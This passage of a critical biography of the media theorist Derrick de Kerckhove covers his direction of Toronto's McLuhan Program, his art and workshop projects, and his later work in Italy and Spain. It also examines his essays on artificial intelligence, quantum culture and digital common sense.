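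He and Olson still organised a major conference on orality and literacy at the university in 1987. Those attending included Havelock, who was in the last year of his life, the psychologist Jerome Bruner and the social critic Ivan Illich. Cayley recorded interviews in a temporary studio in the basement and turned them into a three-hour radio series, in which de Kerckhove appears in every part. The conference is better evidence of the programme's scholarly standing than anything in de Kerckhove's biographical notes, because so many leading people in the field attended.

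### Artists, machines and workshops

By 1995 the programme was "filled with technology", as de Kerckhove put it in the Concerned Netizen interview. He said McLuhan would not have liked this, because McLuhan was happy to talk about technology but did not want to use it. De Kerckhove considered hands-on experiment essential, for the same reason he had looked for proof of the alphabet hypothesis in the brain.

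De Kerckhove may have exaggerated the break with McLuhan. McLuhan's 1965 draft constitution for the Centre, reproduced in the Centre for Culture and Technology's *Vision + History*, includes the aim of devising "new experimental procedures" to identify the psychological and social consequences of technological change. At least on paper, McLuhan wanted the Centre to develop experiments, even if he would have left the equipment to others.

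Some of de Kerckhove's experiments were works of art. In 1989 he curated *Transinteractivity*, which linked Paris and Toronto by video. His biography in ISEA Archives' *Panel Statement*, from a symposium on electronic art, calls it "the world's first video-conference for the arts". The claim depends on a narrow definition, because the artists Kit Galloway and Sherry Rabinowitz had already connected passers-by in New York and Los Angeles by live two-way video in 1980. De Kerckhove knew of both artists and cited them in an article about art and telecommunications, according to Vtape's *In Search of Global Perception* (1988).

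The same list includes Norman White and Doug Back, who made *Telephonic Arm Wrestling* in 1986. DAM's *Hearsay and early telecommunications art* explains that a telephone line connected two motorised devices, one in Paris and one in Toronto, so that each artist could feel the other's push. It is unclear whether the McLuhan Program had any part in the work, but it is a good illustration of de Kerckhove's belief that electronic media extend the sense of touch. Testing his larger claim, that such extensions change people's psychology, would have required studying the participants.

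He also offered workshops in connected intelligence to businesses, governments and universities. According to his biography in the ISEA Archives, the workshops helped small groups think together "in a disciplined and effective way" with digital tools, and he helped design collaborative software that a company called ThinkSmith was developing.

His biographical notes often mention the workshops but don't describe who attended any particular workshop, what problem they worked on or what they came up with. This gap matters because he claimed that connective intelligence was practical and not a theory. There is no sign that he tried the simple, fair test of giving several groups the same problem, having half of them use his method, and asking outsiders to judge the answers.

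### The public figure

De Kerckhove also worked outside the university. In the mid-1990s he appeared at a hearing on the "information highway" held by the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, according to a biographical note from Ars Electronica. He consulted for the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, the French government and the World Economic Forum, according to Monoskop. He also worked for a forecasting institute run by the French media company Vivendi and sat on the cultural committee of Toronto's unsuccessful bid for the 2008 Olympics, according to a biography from UOC, the Barcelona university where he later held a research post.

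Some readers doubted that he was a sound guide to the media. Prabhakar Ragde, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reviewed *The Skin of Culture* for the Toronto *Globe and Mail* in July 1995. He liked the book's range and positive attitude, but found it tiring and badly organised, and wrote that "interdisciplinary should not mean undisciplined". One claim he picked out was that the hula hoop had been a "cognitive response" to television.

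Ragde's more serious objection concerned power. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that the media manufacture consent by narrowing what people debate. By Ragde's account, de Kerckhove answered that television accurately reflects the collective mind, and that a sound bite lasts exactly as long as the time people can give to an issue. Ragde called this a surrender to determinism. The position is awkward for anyone who advises governments, because a regulator has little reason to interfere with television if it merely reflects its audience.

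Jonny Silver directed *Zulu Time*, a documentary about de Kerckhove that the National Film Board of Canada (NFB) co-produced. The film, named after the pilots' term for Greenwich Mean Time, follows him around the world in his "career as media prophet". The synopsis in NFB's *Zulu Time* (1999) places him at the core of "a world think-tank", though the programme was housed in a converted coach house. It also calls him McLuhan's "spiritual inheritor", forever moving between himself and "his double, Marshall McLuhan".

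The part about the double is more perceptive. De Kerckhove's post gave him an audience that few professors of French get, but much of that audience wanted to hear about McLuhan. He knew the risk of imitation and had warned others in 1995, "Don't fool around trying to be McLuhan". Six years after *Zulu Time*, the Ars Electronica festival gave him a two-and-a-half-hour slot to himself on McLuhan's legacy. The announcement, *McLuhan still dead?*, says that McLuhan now had serious detractors "as opposed to frivolous" ones.

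De Kerckhove also brought McLuhan's ideas to business readers in *McLuhan for Managers* (2003), which he wrote with Mark Federman, the programme's chief strategist. The book draws on four questions that McLuhan asked about any new medium: what it enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it brings back from the past, and what it turns into when people push it to an extreme. A manager who asked the last question about email might conclude that a tool for saving time can fill the whole day.

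This was reasonable for McLuhan's successor, since McLuhan himself had written for executives in *Take Today*. The questions are good for producing ideas but much less useful for showing which ones are right, because two managers can give opposite answers and neither can prove the other wrong. De Kerckhove had made the same complaint about McLuhan's aphorisms.

### Honours

The Munk School profile lists his honours. He won an award for experiments in communications at the São Paulo Biennial in 1973, before he became director. In 1995 France gave him the Palmes académiques, a decoration for services to education, and he joined the Club of Rome, a think tank on global problems. He became a fellow of the World Economic Forum in 1998. He later received a communications prize in Gemona (2002), an award from Ericsson in Rome (2003), an honorary degree from Urbino (2004) and a prize from the city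 of Turin (2008).

According to the same list, he held the Papamarkou Chair in Technology and Education at the Library of Congress in Washington from 2004 to 2006, but the Future of Science's biographical note dates the chair to 2004 and 2011. He certainly had it by 2005, when another biography mentioned it as his latest appointment, but it is not clear how long he held it or whether he returned.

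None of these honours came from Canada, and four came from Italy. In 1995 de Kerckhove said that McLuhan had always been rejected in Canada, particularly by the University of Toronto, and still was. De Kerckhove's own honours fit the same pattern, although the list may be incomplete.

### The programme's standing at Toronto

The McLuhan Program remained small. It stayed in the Coach House, the small brick building that McLuhan had used since 1968, and de Kerckhove directed it while remaining a professor in the French department. In 1994 the program joined what is now the Faculty of Information, which gave it a more secure place in the university. In 2009 The Varsity described it as an independent research and teaching unit with significant support from the faculty.

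The same article called the Coach House "quaint but crumbling" and concluded that the university's message was apathy. The writer was a self-confessed McLuhan enthusiast, but the university later asked donors for money to renovate the building, so the complaint about its condition was probably fair. The building's condition reflects more on the university, which was responsible for it, than on de Kerckhove, though raising money was also part of his job.

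The surviving records are another rough guide to the programme's size. The University of Toronto Archives' *University of Toronto. McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology fonds* contains 2.6 metres of records from 1966 to 2005, slightly less than the 2.76 metres of Olson's personal papers. But archives hold only what people hand over, and a director who worked through conferences, workshops and video links may not have left much paper.

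Even the Centre's own history covers these years only briefly. In its account, scholars who had worked closely with McLuhan, including his son Eric, took over after he died, the university's support declined, and the Centre became "a more informal gathering place" instead of a formal research institute. The page doesn't mention de Kerckhove, though he directed the programme for longer than anyone else. It may be too short to list everybody, but it does name the two most recent directors.

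De Kerckhove's main achievement as director was probably to keep the programme going. The university had closed the Centre once and restarted it on a one-year grant, and 25 years later it was still running and known abroad. He was less successful at making it produce research other scholars could build on, though with more money it might have done that too. The 1987 conference came close, but he organised it with Olson, and his later work as director went mostly into workshops, art and talks.

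De Kerckhove took up a post in Naples in 2007 and left the directorship in 2008. Dominique Scheffel-Dunand of York University succeeded him, and in 2009 the faculty launched the Coach House Institute to take charge of the programme. In 2011, the centenary of McLuhan's birth, the university began a $1.8-million campaign to renovate the building and revitalise the programme. The target was about forty times the programme's initial grant, adjusted for inflation.

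Seamus Ross, the dean of the faculty, told Scott in *Global Nerve Centre* that he wanted to draw students back into the Coach House and "bring it alive again". The university planned equipment for remote seminars, considered a new concentration in culture and technology for master's students, and brought back the Monday night seminars of McLuhan's day. Ross's remarks imply that the Coach House had gone quiet, though he was raising money and had a reason to describe it that way. In 2016 the institute became the McLuhan Centre for Culture and Technology. It has since dropped McLuhan from its title and is now the Centre for Culture and Technology, the same name as the centre that the university closed in 1980.

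## Professor and editor in Italy and Spain, from 2007

De Kerckhove moved to Naples through *Rientro dei cervelli* ("return of the brains"), an Italian state scheme that brought academics working abroad, including foreigners like him, to Italian universities. From 2007 to 2010 he held its fellowship in the Faculty of Sociology at the University of Naples Federico II, where he taught the sociology of digital culture, and marketing and new media. This was a change of subject for a professor of French, although he had a doctorate in the sociology of art.

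De Kerckhove told an audience in Milan that he had spent ten years improving his Italian and still didn't think it perfect, according to the transcript in Centro Culturale di Milano's *Artificiale e reale, la sfida* (2024). He also had a personal reason for liking Naples. His parents in Canada owned a lithograph of Vesuvius and the Sorrento coast, and as a child he imagined living there, he told the newspaper *Il Mattino* in an interview excerpted in Zazoom's *Il sociologo de Kerckhove* (2026).

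### Barcelona and Milan

His connection with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university in Barcelona, began before he left Toronto. In 2005 he opened its academic year with an online lecture, "The Biases of Electricity". In it he took up his idea that language has been carried first by speech, then by writing and then by electricity, and he divided the electric stage into analogue, digital and wireless.

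By early 2009 he had an office in Barcelona, where he became research director at IN3, the UOC's internet research institute. According to Rovira's profile in the UOC's own magazine, *Derrick de Kerckhove. McLuhan's Heir*, he was to continue his study of communication, run workshops, advise on innovation and work on digital art. He had done much the same work in Toronto. The Naples fellowship still had a year or more to run, so the two jobs overlapped.

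He cheerfully told Rovira that digital media had ended the "dictatorship of television". He also adapted Montaigne's remark that a well-made head is better than a well-filled one, saying that a well-connected brain is better than a well-stocked one. Montaigne was recommending judgement, which a person exercises alone, whereas connections depend on other people and on machines. De Kerckhove admitted to one worry, that his younger students hardly read.

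In Milan he was a visiting professor at the city's technical university, the Politecnico. A Portuguese version of one of his articles, de Kerckhove (2023), describes him as a professor there, so he was probably still teaching at 78 or 79. He also supervised doctoral students in the Italian branch of the Planetary Collegium, a research network for artists founded by the British artist Roy Ascott. The work suited him, since in Toronto he had treated works of art as experiments.

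His biographies don't reliably show which of these jobs he held when. Dialoghi di Pistoia's *de Kerckhove*, a festival note, lists him as teaching in both Toronto and Naples, years after he left Toronto. The Munk School page gives his title as director of the McLuhan Program and, a few lines later, as former director. By 2022, Fondazione CRC listed Naples among his past activities.

### *The Point of Being* and later books

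Several of his books from these years are collaborations. He and the sociologist Vincenzo Susca wrote *Transpolitica* (2008), on new relations between power and knowledge. He also edited *The Point of Being* (2014), a collection of essays, with the artist and researcher Cristina Miranda de Almeida.

The title is a play on "point of view". A painting in perspective puts the viewer outside the scene, looking in. De Kerckhove thinks that centuries of such pictures, and of reading, have taught people to think of themselves as spectators of the world. The point of being is the bodily sense of being somewhere, which he thinks electronic media are bringing back. *Telephonic Arm Wrestling* is a good example, because the two artists felt each other's push, whereas a camera would only have shown each of them the other's room.

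It is harder to show that electronic media in general have this effect. A phone's map shows its user as a dot seen from above, which is an almost pure point of view. De Kerckhove later complained that navigation apps were taking over people's sense of direction, and he challenged readers to find their way without a phone to an outlying spot only 500 metres from home.

*Oltre Orwell* ("Beyond Orwell", 2020), which he wrote with the journalist Maria Pia Rossignaud, is about the digital twin. Engineers use the term for a data model of a physical object, such as an engine, that they can test in its place. De Kerckhove extends the idea to people. In Milan he described a student, Tatiana, who wrote her thesis on the subject and built a twin of her own, called Tia. Tia holds conversations, stores what people tell it and gathers more information about them each time.

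A related idea is the "digital unconscious", which Italy's Internet Festival defined in its 2020 note on him as everything that is known about you that you do not know. The name is clever because a shop's database may well predict what a customer will buy before the customer has thought of it. But Freud's patients could hope to recover what was in their unconscious, while the data in the digital unconscious belongs to whoever owns the database.

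He then wrote *Quantum Ecology* (2024) with Stefano Calzati, a researcher on digital culture. The book is about how new information technologies will reshape societies. De Kerckhove expects a quantum culture to follow the digital one. In a March 2024 article, he explained the difference with a comparison he had been using for 35 years: a digital computer looking for a needle in a haystack checks one straw after another, while a quantum computer finds it very easily because it checks all the straws at once.

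Physicists have spent years trying to correct the idea that a quantum computer can check every straw in a haystack at once. A machine that could do so would need only one step to search a million straws. The best quantum method needs about 800, and theorists have proved that no quantum computer can do much better. That is still far fewer than the half a million checks an ordinary computer needs on average. The mistake matters more to de Kerckhove than to most people, because seeing everything at once is what would make a quantum culture a new kind of culture rather than a faster digital one.

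### *Media Duemila* and TuttiMedia

*Media Duemila* is a magazine about digital innovation, mostly in Italy and in the media. The journalist Giovanni Giovannini founded it in 1983. The associated Osservatorio TuttiMedia is a media industry forum whose members include the Italian federation of newspaper publishers. It holds meetings, runs training courses for journalists and gives prizes at an annual event called Nostalgia di Futuro ("nostalgia for the future").

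De Kerckhove is scientific director of both the magazine and TuttiMedia. He apparently took on the magazine role after leaving Toronto, though the year is uncertain. Rossignaud directs the magazine and is vice-president of TuttiMedia, according to il Giornale's *Chiusa la XVIIIª edizione Nostalgia di Futuro* (2026). De Kerckhove seems to contribute ideas, through articles and talks at TuttiMedia's events, rather than run either one.

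Il Sole 24 Ore's *Speciale Derrick de Kerckhove* (2024) collects these articles. Most are short and some are very slight. One from March 2023, on whether machine learning can be neutral about gender, consists of two unattributed quoted paragraphs and the comment "I have nothing to add!" In a talk three days later, he argued that machines could not replace a journalist's critical sense and cited a ChatGPT answer as support, which is weak evidence if he was right.

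By then his subject was artificial intelligence, in large part because of his job. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just before the magazine's fortieth anniversary. Publishers, broadcasters and advertisers wanted to know how it would affect them, and TuttiMedia gave de Kerckhove repeated opportunities to tell them.

In April 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen turned down a Sony World Photography Award because he had made the winning picture with AI. De Kerckhove wrote that he had accepted photographs as evidence for over 70 years and had now lost his trust in them for good. He already believed that societies were losing the distinction between fact and opinion, which he called an "epistemological crisis", and by his own account the picture convinced him that this theory had become reality.

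### Meaning and decisions

On 11 May 2023 *Media Duemila* published his longest statement on the subject, which the magazine called a manifesto and made the basis of its anniversary events. He borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari the idea that language is the operating system on which everything else in a community runs. He added his own alphabet hypothesis, treating writing systems as different versions of that operating system. In his view, AI is now replacing it altogether.

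De Kerckhove wrote, "Language produces meaning, algorithms produce decisions." When a city decides who gets a council flat, for example, officials who work through language have to argue about what "need" means, and an applicant can argue back. A program can rank the applicants by score without anybody discussing the word. He fears that people will accept such rankings because they are quick and usually good enough. He thought these machines' answers might be "too good to be ignored".

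He developed the political side over the following year. In Milan in February 2024, he said that society was passing from a realm of meaning to a realm of orders, by which he meant commands for a machine to carry out. That May he wrote that digital culture has no interest in negotiating and organises society without using language. He had already blamed algorithms for steering how people shop and vote, citing Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns.

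The argument is good on what citizens lose when nobody has to give them reasons, but weaker on who is in charge. Somebody chose what the housing score would count, and that choice involved meaning, even if no applicant was present when it was made. De Kerckhove accepted that algorithms follow human instructions, but he usually wrote as if "the machine" were taking over, which makes it harder to see whom a citizen should complain to.

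His proposals were also rather general. He wanted to correct unrealistic ideas about AI, involve the public, keep regulation flexible and develop an international "quantum diplomacy", which he did not explain. A more specific suggestion was to add the industrialisation of disinformation to the risk categories in the European Commission's scheme for regulating AI.

### What machines take over

De Kerckhove's other main concern was what happens to individuals. In November 2023 he told journalists on a TuttiMedia course that people had first moved their memories into their phones and were now handing over their judgement. He asked how we will judge information from outside "if our head becomes empty". He called the process externalisation, a term he had settled on with the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, a guest of TuttiMedia in 2019. People thereby lose "cognitive capital", the stock of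 knowledge and skill that each person builds up through reading, conversation and experience.

This nearly reverses what he told Rovira in 2009, that a well-connected brain was better than a well-stocked one. By 2023 he thought people were in trouble because their brains were no longer well stocked. The change wasn't complete, since he had always worried about students who didn't read, but he doesn't seem to have remarked on it. He had also moved towards McLuhan's side of their old quarrel about computers. In Milan he said that nothing is more hostile to the individual than the digital, and his manifesto echoes McLuhan's "The more they know about you, the less you exist" with "The more LLMs know, the less we do". LLMs are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT.

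His own theory suggests an objection. Writing also moves memory out of the head, as Plato complained, yet de Kerckhove says it gave people private minds, so he needs to explain why language models would have the opposite effect. The manifesto's answer is that language and writing work inside the individual's mind, while language models work from outside the body. But a book is outside the body too, and a person can read a chatbot's answer as critically as a page of Voltaire. A better argument would be that a reader has to practise judgement, while a chatbot's user can skip the practice. He came close to this in March 2024, when he wrote that people don't exercise skills they don't need. Researchers could test this version because it is a claim about habits.

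He was less consistent about whether machines understand anything. The manifesto says that algorithms reach conclusions without comprehension. In March 2024, however, he was impressed by a test of Anthropic's model Claude 3. Researchers had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a large amount of text about programming and business. The model found it and added that the sentence was so out of place that it might have been put there as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention. De Kerckhove took this as a sign of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and concluded that metacognition was programmable and that consciousness might be too. Seven weeks later he was again telling journalists that an algorithm uses words only to give instructions and commands, although a machine that can guess why it was asked a question is doing more than that.

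### Common sense and copyright

The other speaker in Milan was Emanuele Frontoni, a computer scientist at the University of Macerata. He and de Kerckhove discussed whether there could be a "digital common sense", and Frontoni said there was none yet. He argued that ChatGPT refused to explain how to build a hand grenade only because a person had blocked the request, and that it would still make the case for a flat earth because nobody had blocked that.

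A month later de Kerckhove still proposed the term to describe language models. He didn't mention Frontoni, but his definition is close to a reply because it counts the automated safeguards as part of the models' common sense. This has some merit, since children also learn much of their common sense from adults who forbid things. But he defined human common sense as references that a culture shares and people grasp intuitively, and a company's list of blocked requests meets neither condition.

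The term also had a legal purpose. De Kerckhove wanted most AI answers to count as common property, like ordinary speech. In September 2023 he had proposed that people could claim copyright in their questions to an AI but, with some exceptions, not in its answers, and that the companies would be paid as a public service. He thought authors whose work had gone into the models might receive some compensation, perhaps through collecting societies, as musicians do, but in Milan he said he was writing an article "against copyright". This took some independence, because newspaper publishers belonged to TuttiMedia and many publishers wanted AI companies to pay for their articles.

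He was more flattering to journalists, telling them in May 2024 that they were the last line of defence for the exchange of meaning between human beings. Three months earlier he had told the Milan audience that ChatGPT was already producing 90% of the world's newspaper articles, "and it's the truth". He gave no source, and the claim was certainly false.

Still, he did not consider himself a pessimist. In June 2023 he wrote that *Media Duemila* did not share the common fear of AI, because societies had always found a new balance after the struggles brought by new technology. He liked to quote Giovannini, who had said in 1983 that glorifying technology and demonising it both exaggerate its power. This is limited comfort, though, since he said in Milan that the transition would take twenty or thirty years, compared with two hundred years of religious war after print. He had told Rovira that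 he followed McLuhan's advice never to predict anything he had not already seen.

### Present position

In November 2026 de Kerckhove, in his early eighties and still scientific director of *Media Duemila* and TuttiMedia, gave one of the two opening speeches at the eighteenth Nostalgia di Futuro, at Luiss university in Rome. According to il Giornale, he said that common sense now had to cover a shared mental space that is becoming global, and that generative AI moves the sources of knowledge out of the user's inner life. He also said that the Goncourt had given a literary prize to a work written by AI, which he took as a sign that people were getting used to it.

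The other opening speaker, Francesco Giorgino, a professor at Luiss, preferred the term technological "probabilism" to determinism, to leave room for uncertainty. He may not have been thinking of de Kerckhove, who had long been a determinist. Luigi Fiorentino, who heads the Italian government's department for information and publishing, cited de Kerckhove's warnings about digital common sense and added that AI summaries of the news could leave everyone with the same interpretation. In 2024 de Kerckhove had presented digital common sense mainly as something to defend.

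A few days later, on 13 November, he was due to speak in Florence at a conference on AI and craft businesses more than a century old. In an interview with the newspaper *La Nazione*, excerpted by Zazoom, he said he had never looked into the question specifically, then based his answer on how generative AI works. He also said that AI would not annihilate humanity but that everything depended on us, which gave people's choices more weight than he had when he spoke to Malta.
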